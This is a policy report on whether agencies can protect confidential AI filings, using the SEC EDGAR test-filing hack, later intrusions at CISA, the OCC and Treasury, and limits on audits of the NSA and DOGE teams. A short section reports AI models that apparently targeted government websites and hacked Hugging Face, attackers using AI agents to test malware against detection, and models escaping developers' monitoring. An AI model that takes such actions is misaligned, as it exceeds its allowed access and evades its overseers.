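EDGAR is a closer precedent for AI filings than OPM's personnel records. The law requires companies to file there, so they must rely on the SEC's security even if they don't trust it. US authorities say the thieves, unlike those who breached OPM, were criminals who wanted to trade on the documents, and trading leaves records that investigators can follow.

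### Why unpublished filings were worth stealing

EDGAR (Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis, and Retrieval) receives more than 1.7 million filings a year, according to MeriTalk. Companies must use it to report everything from share sales by top executives to regulatory investigations (Treasury & Risk, 2017). The SEC's inspector general, Hoecker (2018), wrote in *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* that 18 of the agency's 23 major business functions relied on the system.

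Most of these documents soon become public, so they are valuable to a thief mainly before publication. A trader who reads a company's quarterly results an hour early can buy shares ahead of good news or bet against the company ahead of bad news.

EDGAR also accepts test filings, which let a company check that the system can process a document before submitting it for real. A company with an important announcement has good reason to test the actual document, because a formatting mistake might not show up in a dummy version. The SEC doesn't publish test filings, but in 2016 it stored them on servers that the hackers could reach.

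Criminals also abused EDGAR in other ways. One person filed a false takeover bid there to push up a company's share price. The court sentenced the person to 24 months in prison and ordered them to forfeit $3,914.08.

### How the news reached the chairman

The flaw was in the part of EDGAR that handled test filings. BenefitsPRO (2017) reported that, according to the SEC, its staff patched the flaw promptly after discovering it. That was faster than many repairs at Commerce or OPM, where known weaknesses stayed open for months or years. The SEC did much worse at working out what the hackers had taken and telling its leaders.

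Jay Clayton became chairman in May 2017 and began a review of the agency's cybersecurity. He learned of the intrusion only in August, through an investigation by the SEC's enforcement division. He then ordered an internal review, according to his Senate testimony, which the law firm Hunton (2017) quoted. The internal review and the investigation indicated that the hackers had seen unpublished filings and that someone might have traded on them.

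Clayton announced the intrusion on September 20, 2017, in a long statement on cybersecurity. Michael Piwowar, another SEC commissioner, said the same day that he had only recently learned of it (Piwowar (2017), in *Statement on Cybersecurity*). Piwowar had been acting chairman earlier that year, and in March he had received a copy of the inspector general's yearly security audit. The audit made 21 recommendations, but the published version does not mention the theft.

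The SEC's first public account was also incomplete. The agency initially believed that the hackers had not reached any personal information. It then found that one of the test filings they had opened contained the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of two people, as The Hedge Fund Journal reported. The SEC discovered this many months after it had fixed the flaw.

### The civil and criminal cases

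In January 2019 the SEC sued Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian whom it accused of the hacking, along with six traders in California, Ukraine and Russia and two companies. The SEC alleged that Ieremenko got around EDGAR's login controls and copied test filings that contained companies' earnings. The traders allegedly used this information to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, and made at least $4.1 million.

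Federal prosecutors in New Jersey brought criminal charges against Ieremenko and another Ukrainian, Artem Radchenko. According to the indictment, a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. on May 19, 2016, and the hackers copied it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a trader bought about $2.4 million worth of the company's shares. The company announced its results at 4:02, and the trader sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000.

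A security alert read the next morning would have come too late to stop that trade. Such a document loses its value within half an hour, so an agency has to prevent the theft. A summary of a model's dangerous capabilities in an AI filing, by contrast, may stay sensitive for years. The agency then has more time to limit the damage, but the thief also has longer to use what was stolen.

The prosecutors also accused the two men of sending fake emails to get into the SEC's network and of infecting computers with malware. If they are right, patching one flaw in EDGAR would not have proved that the hackers were gone.

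The SEC had already sued Ieremenko and many others in 2015 over the theft of unpublished press releases from newswire services, which companies use to distribute their announcements. The agency therefore had good reason to expect thieves to look for the same information elsewhere, and its own servers were an obvious target.

Both men were still at large in July 2020, when the State Department offered up to $1 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of each. Neither had been tried, so the profits and the details of the hacking were still allegations.

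### What auditors had examined

Auditors reviewed the SEC often in these years, but the public record does not show that any of them examined the part of EDGAR that failed.

Congress's audit body, GAO, reported on the security of part of EDGAR in April 2016, a month before the first alleged trades. *Information Security* (2016) grew out of GAO's yearly audit of the SEC's financial statements, so it concentrated on systems that affected the agency's own accounts, including the EDGAR subsystem that tracks the fees companies pay. The theft of a company's earnings report would not change those accounts, so the test-filing component had no obvious place in the audit.

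GAO found weaknesses that could have helped an intruder move around the network. The SEC had not always restricted the traffic passing through its internal firewalls, and it had not applied firewall rules on three of the four machines GAO checked. Twenty users shared one password on several servers used for live work, software development and testing. GAO made 6 public recommendations and another 30 in a report with limited distribution.

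GAO wrote that these weaknesses did not amount to a material weakness or even a significant deficiency. That judgment concerned the reliability of the SEC's financial reporting, but a company could easily have misread it as reassurance that its filings were safe. In November 2017, after the intrusion became public, the SEC reported a material weakness in its control over agency operations because of cybersecurity risks.

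The inspector general's yearly FISMA audits covered the whole security program. The table gives their main results for the three fiscal years around the intrusion.

| Fiscal year | Published | Systems sampled | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | June 2016 | 8 of 62 | 27 systems had no current authorization |
| 2016 | March 2017 | 8 of 18 | Not effective; level 3 for responding to incidents |
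| 2017 | March 2018 | 5 of 41 | Not effective; level 2 for responding to incidents |

The inspector general blacked out the names of the sampled systems in the first two audits, so outsiders can't tell whether EDGAR was among them. Even if it was, the auditors probably wouldn't have found a flaw in the software that handled test filings. They mainly reviewed each system's security paperwork and interviewed the people responsible for it, which could have revealed an expired authorization.

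The number of listed systems also fell from 62 to 18 in a year. The SEC had told the auditors that it was reclassifying some applications as minor and grouping them under larger systems, partly to reduce the number that needed their own authorization. This probably explains much of the fall. The auditors looked at eight systems both times, so their sample rose from 13 percent of the listed systems to 44 percent.

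The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the SEC's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2016) came out on June 2, two weeks after the trade described in the indictment. Some of the 27 missing authorizations had expired as early as December 2011. The inspector general had told Congress in April that an older recommendation about authorizations was among the office's most important or urgent. The SEC blamed a shortage of contractors to prepare the paperwork.

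The committee responsible for overseeing such risks was supposed to meet every month, but it had held no scheduled meeting since March 2015, and two of its four voting seats were vacant. All eight sampled systems had overdue plans for fixing known weaknesses. The owners of two systems said they were not trying to fix problems recorded about six years earlier, in 2010, because the SEC was going to replace those systems.

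These findings describe an agency that had lost track of its risks, but they do not identify the flaw in EDGAR. Renewing an authorization might have led someone to test the flawed component. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether EDGAR's authorization had expired, or whether the assessors would have found the flaw.

GAO's next report, published in July 2017, covered the SEC's controls as of September 2016, when the alleged trading was still going on. By then the SEC had resolved 47 of 58 earlier recommendations, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2017). But it had not fully set up a system for detecting intrusions and did not always fully encrypt sensitive information (Fortune's *SEC Fails to Take Some Basic Cybersecurity Precautions* (2017)). Clayton learned of the intrusion in August 2017.

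GAO also recommended that the SEC continuously scan its operating systems, databases and network devices for weaknesses. In July 2018, GAO confirmed that the SEC was doing so for its key systems. Such scans are best at finding known faults in widely used products, so they might have missed a flaw in software written specially for EDGAR.

One earlier audit focused on EDGAR, though the inspector general published it eight days after Clayton's announcement. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the SEC's Progress in Enhancing and Redesigning the Electronic Data* (2017) reviewed 6 of the 29 updates made to the system between October 2013 and September 2016. It found that staff had not consistently followed the rules for controlling changes to the software. Poor control of changes can let a security flaw through, but the audit mainly examined how well the SEC was managing the work and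 its contractor. The public summary does not mention the test-filing component.

### A good score for incident response

The audit for fiscal year 2016 is the most revealing because it covered much of the period of the alleged thefts. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the SEC's Compliance With the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2017) rated the agency at level 2 for identifying risks, protecting systems and detecting attacks, and gave it a higher rating, level 3, for responding to incidents.

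The auditors worked from June 2016 to January 2017, so they were at the SEC when its staff dealt with the intrusion, or soon afterward. They based the rating on their own review and on information from the SEC's technology office, which was responsible for security and best placed to know about the intrusion. The audit formally covered events only up to September 30, 2016, and staff may have found the intrusion later. Even so, the rating greatly overstated how well the SEC would handle a serious theft.

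The auditors had found that the SEC sometimes took up to 14 days to report a confirmed incident to the federal government's computer emergency team, although agencies had to do so within one hour. The inspector general asked the SEC to report incidents on time and to add rules to its incident policies on when staff must notify the inspector general's office. The SEC agreed to both changes. This was sensible advice about reporting outside the technology office, but the published audit did not cover whether the chairman would be told of a theft.

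A year later, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the SEC's Compliance With the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2018) lowered the rating for incident response to level 2. The auditors found that the rules for sharing information about incidents were unclear, and warned that the right people might not receive it in time. In records of 12 incidents, they found that staff had not consistently written down each step they took. In one case, the same person had written the record and checked its quality.

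The SEC's lower rating may not mean that it became worse at responding during that year. The questions had changed, and the auditors now knew about a major failure, which may have made them look harder at how information moved through the agency. The lower rating was more accurate, but it came more than a year after the theft.

### The 2018 evaluation of EDGAR

Clayton asked Inspector General Hoecker to review how the SEC had handled the intrusion. Hoecker's office gave the commissioners its findings on the intrusion in July 2018 but did not publish them. In September it issued a broader report on EDGAR's security from fiscal years 2015 to 2017, with 14 recommendations.

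Hoecker summarized the broader report in his statement that October, saying the SEC had not managed EDGAR with the care such an important system needed. Some protections were missing, and others did not work as intended. The agency also lacked an effective process for handling incidents, which had hampered its response. The SEC's own lawyers reached similar conclusions in a separate review.

This contradicts the level 3 rating for incident response, or at least shows that the rating was little guide to EDGAR. One explanation is that the yearly audit covered procedures across the agency, while the 2018 evaluation focused on one system. The evaluators also knew where to look because of the intrusion.

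Hoecker's office noted that recommendations still open from its earlier work should address some of the problems it found in EDGAR. The SEC might have been better prepared if it had acted on those recommendations sooner, but the public summary doesn't identify them or say whether they would have kept the hackers out.

The SEC set up a group to lead urgent security work, including improvements to EDGAR, and planned clearer rules for reporting incidents to senior officials. It also stopped collecting Social Security numbers and birth dates on several EDGAR forms that did not need them, which limits the personal data another hacker could steal.

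### Staff who fix a flaw but do not report a theft

The public record doesn't explain why the news didn't reach the SEC's leaders. Staff may have known that the hackers had taken valuable documents and failed to say so. Or they may have seen the problem as a software fault, fixed it and never investigated what the hackers had copied. The second explanation fits the SEC's late discovery of the personal information, but Hoecker's findings on the intrusion aren't public, so this is only a guess.

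The people who can patch a system may not understand how valuable its contents are. An engineer who finds a flaw in a test area may not realize, as a securities lawyer would, that the area holds unpublished earnings reports. An agency that holds AI filings could have the same problem. Its security staff might repair a server without realizing that a stolen file described an unfixed flaw in widely used software, and the company that filed the report would not know that it needed to act.

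The SEC was also unusually well placed to discover this theft, because investigating suspicious trades is part of its job. A foreign intelligence service that read a stolen AI risk summary would have no reason to buy shares. If security staff at the agency holding the summary did not report the loss, there might be no other investigators to discover it.

Auditors could test this part of an agency's defenses fairly easily by taking a fictitious filing in a simulated attack and recording how long the agency's head and the company named in the filing took to learn what was missing. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, staff learned that fictitious records had been stolen four days later, but the published findings focus on the technical response. The SEC would have done well in 2016 on a test that ended when staff fixed the vulnerability.

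### Real filings in a test area

Companies used EDGAR's test filings to check documents they were about to publish, so the test area held important information. People often assume that test areas don't. Security staff may then monitor them less closely, and auditors who choose systems by their official purpose may skip them, which puts that information at risk.

The shared password that GAO found worked both on servers for live work and on those for the SEC's own software development and testing, so an intruder who learned it in one environment could have used it in the other. An auditor therefore needs to check what a test area contains and what it connects to.

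Companies had to file through EDGAR, but they could have reduced their exposure by putting invented figures in test filings. AI developers would be wise to do the same if a new office such as New York's invites them to try its system before the first reports are due. The office can't rely on every developer to use dummy text, so it should protect the trial version as though it held real reports.

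### The SEC's audits since 2018

The SEC acted on many of its auditors' recommendations after the intrusion. By October 2018, the inspector general had closed 19 of the 21 recommendations from the fiscal year 2016 audit and all 9 from the audit of EDGAR's updates. Only 1 of the 20 from the fiscal year 2017 audit was closed, but the SEC had received those just six months earlier.

Other confidential information remained exposed in ways the yearly audits did not cover. In June 2018 the inspector general reported on outside experts who helped the SEC's enforcement lawyers and sometimes received unpublished information about companies and investors. Auditors reviewed 21 contracts involving 113 people and found that more than half of these people had either not signed the required nondisclosure agreement or signed it only after starting work. The auditors found no evidence that an unauthorized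 person had obtained the information. A government office that hires specialists to read AI risk reports could easily let them start work without signed agreements too.

In the evaluation for fiscal year 2024, Sikich reported that the SEC could still improve how it handled certain incidents, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2024). Sikich also called for better control of removable storage devices, which an employee could use to carry files out of the building.

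The SEC's level 3 rating for fiscal year 2025 is somewhat better than the mix of level 2 and level 3 ratings from the time of the intrusion, but the comparison is rough because the questions and scoring have changed. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2025 Independent Evaluation of the SEC's Implementation* (2026) doesn't name the sampled systems, so companies still can't tell whether EDGAR was one of them.

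## Intrusions at other agencies that hold companies' secrets

The hackers who stole from the SEC used a flaw in its filing system, but later intruders reached companies' confidential information, or came close to it, by other routes. CISA, the Treasury Department, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) disclosed such intrusions between 2024 and 2025. The OCC is an independent bureau of Treasury that regulates national banks. CISA and Treasury also help run the new clearinghouse for software flaws, so their security records are directly relevant to AI companies.

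### CISA's chemical-security tool

Between June 2007 and July 2023, companies that held dangerous chemicals used the Chemical Security Assessment Tool to tell the federal government which chemicals they had, how they stored them and how each site was laid out. High-risk facilities also filed a security plan and an assessment of their own vulnerabilities. Such an assessment closely resembles an AI developer's risk summary, because in both the government requires a company to write down weak points that would show a thief where to attack.

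On January 23, 2024, an intruder broke into an Ivanti device that controlled remote connections to the tool. The intruder installed a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider send commands to a machine, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on January 26 and took the system offline. In a June letter to the companies, CISA (2024) reported no evidence that the intruder had moved beyond the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted everything in the tool and kept the keys where an intruder with that kind of access could not reach them.

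A finding of "no evidence" is weak when an agency keeps poor records, but CISA could also explain why copying readable files would have been difficult. It found the intruder within three days and, as far as its letter shows, without outside help, while OPM and the SEC did much worse.

CISA was slower to warn the companies, in a letter dated June 20, almost five months after the discovery. Journalists had reported the incident in March, and CISA confirmed then that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. If the files had described unfixed software flaws, the companies would have needed the warning within days.

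CISA also could not contact the employees and visitors whom the program had checked for terrorist ties, because it had never collected their addresses. It asked the companies to notify them voluntarily. Collecting less personal data had, however, limited what a thief could take.

Homeland Security's inspector general had rated the whole department effective for fiscal year 2022, with a level 3 for detecting attacks. CISA's quick discovery is consistent with that rating, but one incident isn't enough to confirm it for such a large department.

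### The bank regulator's email

The OCC's examiners collect unpublished information about banks' finances, including problems that could frighten depositors. In May 2023, hackers took over one of the agency's service accounts, which software uses to do automated work. The account had administrator powers over the OCC's Microsoft email system and did not require a second proof of identity, according to Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025).

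The hackers had access to about 103 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails, according to a draft of the OCC's letter to Congress cited in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). The mailboxes belonged to senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors, among others. The hackers had access for more than 20 months, until Microsoft's security team noticed unusual activity and told the OCC on February 11, 2025. The OCC confirmed the breach and disabled the account the next day.

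In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) said that the incident had affected a "limited number" of email accounts and that there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On April 8 it told Congress that this was a major incident involving highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The SEC had also understated its loss at first. Staff at both agencies stopped the intrusion quickly once they knew about it but needed much longer to work out what the intruder had seen.

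CyberScoop described the incident as a theft, while the OCC wrote of "unauthorized access". The distinction matters less for secrets than for money, because someone who has read an email knows what it contains even without keeping a copy. On April 14, the OCC told bank chief executives in a letter that it was still checking whether any of the information had appeared on the dark web, where criminals sell stolen data.

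The OCC had email logs going back to 2022, which helped it identify the mailboxes, dates and messages involved by mid-April. It promised to notify each bank whose information the intruder had seen. An agency without such logs might have had to tell every bank to assume its information had been exposed.

The OCC had done well in its last audit, with Treasury's inspector general rating its security program at level 4 for fiscal year 2024, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025). An outside security company also checked the OCC for advanced intruders in March 2024 and found none. But the company examined the OCC's on-premises network, and the intruder had by then been in the OCC's cloud email for about ten months.

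The agency's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings". His wording suggests that someone inside the OCC may have noticed a relevant weakness earlier. Long-standing deficiencies are hard to reconcile with a level 4 rating, unless the audit did not test the affected areas or the deficiencies had little effect on the average.

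The OCC received level 4 again for fiscal year 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). This second rating is easier to defend because the agency had by then reset its passwords and other login details throughout the Microsoft system, begun tightening its cloud settings and increased its supervision of the contractor that managed its email.

### Treasury's remote-support service

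Treasury's headquarters used a cloud service from BeyondTrust to give its staff remote technical support. On December 8, 2024, BeyondTrust told Treasury that an intruder had obtained a key that protected the service. The Department of the Treasury (2024) informed the Senate Banking Committee on December 30 that the intruder could use the key to take control of employees' computers and open unclassified documents on them.

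Treasury attributed the intrusion to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless," according to Fortune (2025).

Treasury did not disclose how many computers the intruder reached or what kinds of documents were on them, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024). Murphy and Bleiberg reported that one computer belonged to Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary. DW's *China slams claims of cyberattack on US Treasury* (2024) described the documents as stolen, but Treasury confirmed in its letter only that the intruder accessed them.

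SecurityWeek reported that the hackers targeted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and the office that runs US sanctions. The committee reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and companies give it confidential details of their deals and technology. Those filings resemble what an AI developer might submit, but the public accounts do not establish that the hackers obtained any of them.

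Treasury's inspector general published the yearly security audit of the department's unclassified systems on September 10, 2024, three months before BeyondTrust's warning. Six of the audit's recommendations were still open at the end of March 2026, according to the inspector general. Two more were open from a separate review, published the same day as the audit, of how Treasury reported certain security incidents.

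Outsiders can't tell whether any of these recommendations dealt with remote-support services, because the inspector general's list shows only how many came from each audit. For the fiscal year 2023 audit, Treasury OIG withheld the text of both open recommendations as sensitive. At least 23 recommendations from the yearly audits for 2021 to 2025 remained open, not counting those on national security systems. Twelve came from the newest audit, then six months old, but two dated from October 2021.

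### Where the intruders got in

| Case | Way in | Time before discovery | Information at risk | Evidence of theft | Latest audit result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, January 2024 | A supplier's remote-access device | At most three days | Chemical facilities' weaknesses and security plans | None found; CISA had encrypted the data | Whole department effective in fiscal year 2022 |
| OCC, May 2023 to February 2025 | An administrator-level email account | More than 20 months | Banks' financial condition | Intruder had access to about 150,000 emails | Level 4 for fiscal year 2024 |
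| Treasury, December 2024 | A stolen key to a supplier's support service | No official figure; perhaps about a week | Unclassified documents on staff computers | Intruder opened documents; copying not confirmed | September 2024 audit, with six recommendations open in March 2026 |

Two of the three intrusions began with a supplier's product and one with an email account, rather than in a filing database. The 2023 breach of email at the Commerce and State departments, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software, also began outside a filing database.

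The OCC case should worry AI developers most. Banks can send the agency documents through two dedicated systems, BankNet and Large File Transfer, and the OCC regularly paid for simulated attacks on BankNet. It reported no breach of either system, though it asked the security company Mandiant to check both. The intruder found the secrets in email, where staff and banks had discussed them. An auditor could have given the filing systems the highest rating in 2024 while an intruder was reading what banks had filed, or summaries of it, in examiners' inboxes.

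The same could easily happen with AI filings. An official who receives a developer's risk summary through a secure website may attach it to an email for a colleague, and an audit of the website would not reveal that. Auditors would have to choose a few filings and trace where every copy went.

Suppliers are harder for an inspector general to examine. The IG metrics include questions about them, and an auditor can ask how much access an agency gives to a support service. Treasury's auditors had little chance of discovering that BeyondTrust would lose a key, but they might have asked why one key could give access to so many computers.

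Suppliers also discovered two of the three intrusions. That is a point in favor of large cloud companies, which can watch many customers at once and recognize odd behavior. A small store of AI filings on an agency's own server would have no such company watching it. Nobody noticed the auditors' simulated attack on one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's networks.

GAO's planned review of the summer 2026 break-in at Homeland Security's information network may add a more recent case.

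### Attackers who use AI

Officials did not mention AI in their accounts of these three intrusions, but later attackers have used it. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) concluded that AI increases the reach and speed of traditional attacks. AI helps attackers write convincing fake emails, and AI agents can now carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. GAO added that the government was still not keeping pace with the threats.

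In one of GAO's examples, from June 2026, an attacker used several AI agents as a malware laboratory, assigning them to find new techniques in security research, test them against different companies' security products and report which ones escaped detection. An auditor can therefore be less assured by seeing that an agency has installed such a product. Commerce's auditors evaded detection software for about nine days by working carefully, and an attacker who can practice against the same software may do better.

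In another example, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to attack many targets. The attacker reportedly broke into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The older audit finding that an intruder would probably need moderate to significant skill to break into state Medicaid systems is therefore less reassuring if criminals can get much of that skill from an AI service.

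In its June 2026 report, the OCC similarly warned Congress that AI lowers "the barrier to entry" for attackers who target banks and helps them find and exploit flaws quickly. The agency's own systems face the same attackers as the banks it supervises.

AI companies' own models may also threaten government systems. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its advanced models may have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). Former officials had warned the month before that autonomous agents could break into government systems without anyone intending it. Targeting a website is not the same as breaking into it, but OpenAI's agents had already hacked Hugging Face that July.

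The intruders that an agency has to keep out of its AI filings could include the models those filings describe. The filings might also explain how earlier models escaped their developers' monitoring. An agent could expose the filings while pursuing some other task, even if it wasn't seeking them.

### A yearly audit and a three-day intrusion

The intruder at CISA entered and left within three days. The SEC's evaluation for fiscal year 2025 took about a year from the start of fieldwork to publication. Many intrusions that short could happen in that time without the evaluators being present for any of them.

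Yearly audits can also miss long intrusions. Treasury's inspector general published two audits of the department's unclassified systems, in January and September 2024, while the hackers had access to the OCC's email. The auditors, like those at OPM, were not looking for intruders.

Even so, yearly audits are often frequent enough to find the weakness that an intruder will use. The OCC's service account apparently lacked multifactor authentication throughout those 20 months, so an auditor who tested it in either year could have reported the problem. The difficulty was choosing that account to test from among all the others.

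Faster attacks make slow repairs more dangerous. On most of the systems evaluators sampled, the IRS missed its 30-day deadline for fixing critical flaws. Even if an agency met that deadline, an attacker whose AI tools can exploit a new flaw within days would have most of the month to use it. Auditing twice a year would do little for an agency like Treasury, which still had recommendations open after more than four years. Daily automated checks would help more, provided someone acts on the results.

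### How far basic protections still go

Much of the evidence about AI-assisted attacks also supports the case for ordinary security measures. In GAO's February example, AI let an unskilled attacker try many more devices, but the ones breached had weak passwords and required no second proof of identity, weaknesses that auditors have complained about for years. GAO lists better use of fundamental security practices among its options for policymakers.

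The three intrusions give mixed support to this view. At CISA, encryption and quick detection seem to have worked. A second proof of identity might have kept the hackers out of the OCC's email, but that is harder to require for a service account, since software can't answer a prompt on a phone. The OCC could have restricted where the account could log in from. This might have blocked the account's logins that investigators traced to a commercial service that hides users' locations.

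As at OPM, a written remedy existed before the OCC discovered its breach. CISA had already issued a binding order on secure cloud settings, and the OCC reported in April 2025 that it was bringing its Microsoft system into line with that order.

Basic security practices would have helped Treasury less. The key was stolen from BeyondTrust, so no password policy at Treasury could have prevented the theft. Treasury could still have limited the damage by keeping sensitive documents off ordinary workstations. Requiring staff to approve each remote session could also have limited it, unless the stolen key let the intruder bypass the approval.

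GAO found that AI also helps defenders search network records and find software flaws before attackers do. But GAO found no widely accepted way to measure how good generative AI is at attack or defense, so nobody can yet say with much confidence which side gains more. Basic protections probably still stop most unskilled attackers, though GAO's examples do not show how well they work against skilled attackers with the same tools.

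### The breaches nobody can count

These cases are a poor sample of breaches because they include only those that someone discovered and made public. If Microsoft had not contacted the OCC, the agency would have entered its fiscal year 2025 audit with a level 4 rating and no known intrusion.

The same problem affects the pattern in the table. Suppliers have many customers and a commercial reason to investigate when their products fail, so intrusions through their products may be more likely to be discovered. Thefts from an obscure filing database, by an employee or a patient foreign intelligence service, could be just as common and remain unknown, so these three cases don't show that filing databases are safe.

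Whether an intrusion is disclosed depends on reporting rules as well as on whether anyone discovers it. FISMA requires federal agencies to tell Congress about major incidents, and Treasury's policy treats any intrusion by an advanced state-backed group as major. The OCC took almost two months to decide that its breach was major. An incident that an agency considers minor may never become public, and incidents on classified systems, such as those the NSA may use to test AI models, are even less likely to be disclosed.

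FISMA's reporting duty does not cover the state offices in California and New York. State data breach laws mainly cover personal information, which an AI developer's risk summary may not contain. If someone copied a summary, the public might hear about it only if the office or the developer chose to announce it.

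## Where auditors cannot look or are refused

FISMA has a separate rule for choosing who evaluates national security systems. Officials who test AI models' hacking abilities will probably store much of what they learn on such systems. Auditors may not get an agency's records even where they have a legal right to see them. In 2025 and 2026, several agencies did not give GAO the records it needed to establish who could use the agencies' data.

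### Who evaluates classified systems

*Public Printing and Documents*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains FISMA, normally leaves the yearly evaluation to an agency's inspector general or to an outside auditor the inspector general chooses. For national security systems, only "an entity designated by the agency head" may do the work. The agency head, who is responsible for those systems, can pick the inspector general but does not have to, even though the evaluation is still supposed to be independent.

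Agencies also share less of the results. OMB receives only a summary and assessment of the part of an evaluation that covers national security systems. Evaluations of intelligence systems can go to Congress only through its oversight committees. FISMA does not entitle a company to see the results, even if one of the evaluated systems holds the company's unreleased model.

Another provision in the same title of the U.S. Code lets the head of an intelligence agency exempt a national security system from the cybersecurity requirements for such systems. The NSA's director, as National Manager for National Security Systems, writes the procedures for these exemptions. Congress's intelligence committees get a yearly report on the exemptions, but an AI developer would probably never hear that the computers storing its secrets were exempt.

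Much of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public account of a classified system's weaknesses would be most useful to foreign intelligence services that want to break into it. But a one-word verdict on an agency's security program is of very little use to an attacker, and the NSA's inspector general has published one.

Which rule applies depends on where a filing is stored. If Treasury staff keep a report of a software flaw on the department's ordinary network, Treasury's inspector general can examine how they protect it. If they send a copy to the NSA and officials there store it on a classified system, an evaluator chosen by the agency's head examines how they protect that copy.

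### What is known about the NSA's security

Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA's director responsible for the classified threshold for covered frontier models and for deciding which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while cleared officials keep the final decision. The centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding.

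The proposal might make the tests more accurate, but a developer would not learn from it whether the NSA's own computers are secure. Thieves could also steal a model or its test results from any research center that received them, so someone would have to audit the centers too.

The NSA could end up with a large collection of companies' AI secrets. A senior official there wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing program. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process remained confidential. Outsiders therefore can't list the companies whose secrets the agency holds, let alone check how it stores them.

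The best public evidence on the agency's defenses is a paragraph in NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). An accounting firm tested the NSA's information security program between October 2024 and May 2025 and found it ineffective because it fell short of level 4. The firm made 13 findings, covering every function except Respond. It blamed managers for not consistently carrying out and enforcing the agency's security policies.

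Inspectors general gave Commerce and the SEC the same verdict. It is uncomfortable for the NSA, whose work includes breaking into other people's computers. But developers will find it hard to judge how worried to be, because the published paragraph does not name the systems the firm tested, rate each function separately or describe the faults. The testing also ended a year before Trump signed the order, so the firm could not have examined anything the NSA has since built for AI models.

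NSA OIG reported that the agency cooperated fully, did not delay or restrict access to records, and agreed with all the recommendations. The OIG's list of unfinished recommendations goes back to March 2011. The list gives only report and recommendation numbers, so the public can't tell which ones concern computer security.

GAO's legal authority at the NSA is weaker. FISMA requires the head of GAO to evaluate agencies' information security periodically, and GAO can ask an intelligence agency for records. But federal law does not let GAO sue for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

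### California's Office of Emergency Services

FISMA does not cover California's Office of Emergency Services. The State Auditor can examine the office, usually because a legislative committee asks or a law requires it. The state's Department of Technology must also have at least 35 state bodies undergo an independent security assessment each year, which the state's Military Department may carry out. The Department of Technology must consult the Office of Emergency Services about this program, so the office advises on a program that covers its own computers. The detailed results are confidential. An AI developer cannot count on the office being assessed in any given year, or on hearing about an assessment afterward.

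### Six agencies and the DOGE teams

GAO's legal authority is much clearer at civilian agencies, but it recently failed to get what it asked for at six of them. It was reviewing the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created by executive order on January 20, 2025, to cut costs and modernize the government's software. The order told agency heads to give DOGE's central staff "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. Agencies also set up their own DOGE teams.

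Those records would have included an unclassified AI filing. DOGE's temporary organization closed on July 4, 2026, but GAO's *DOGE* (2026) notes that the teams inside agencies could continue.

From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO reviewed which systems the teams could use and whether the agencies had made them follow security rules. Four agencies reported that their teams had access to a total of more than 23 systems, used for contracts, grants, personnel and finances. GAO did not find that anyone had stolen or misused anything, but it could not check whether team members were able to view personal information or change data in those systems.

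The table shows how each agency responded. It draws on GAO's findings, Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), and *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026) from Bureaucracy Times, a sardonic blog.

| Agency | What it gave GAO | Why it held back the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Access levels for eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four had security training | Called the review a "fishing expedition" that burdened its staff |
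| Department of Education | Confirmation that two of six team members had access; security rules signed by five of the six | Lawsuits; no guarantee that GAO would keep staff details confidential |
| SEC | Proof of basic training for two team members; partial background-check records | Only a committee or its chair may request an audit; the law protects some of the information |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information on access; nothing on security rules | GAO cannot audit at the request of a committee's ranking member |
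| Small Business Administration | Nothing on access or security rules | Gave no reason |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing on access or security rules | Confirmed in June 2026 that it would neither answer nor explain |

The lawmakers who asked for the review were Democrats, including ranking members (the most senior minority-party members of their committees). The CFPB's chief legal officer wrote that GAO was acting for a few members of Congress who wanted to harass the bureau, according to Bureaucracy Times. The bureau declined a closing meeting to discuss the disagreement but asked GAO to print its letter in the report, which GAO did.

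Only Bureaucracy Times reports the SEC's argument about who may request an audit. The argument is consistent with *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which reports that two agencies had challenged GAO's authority.

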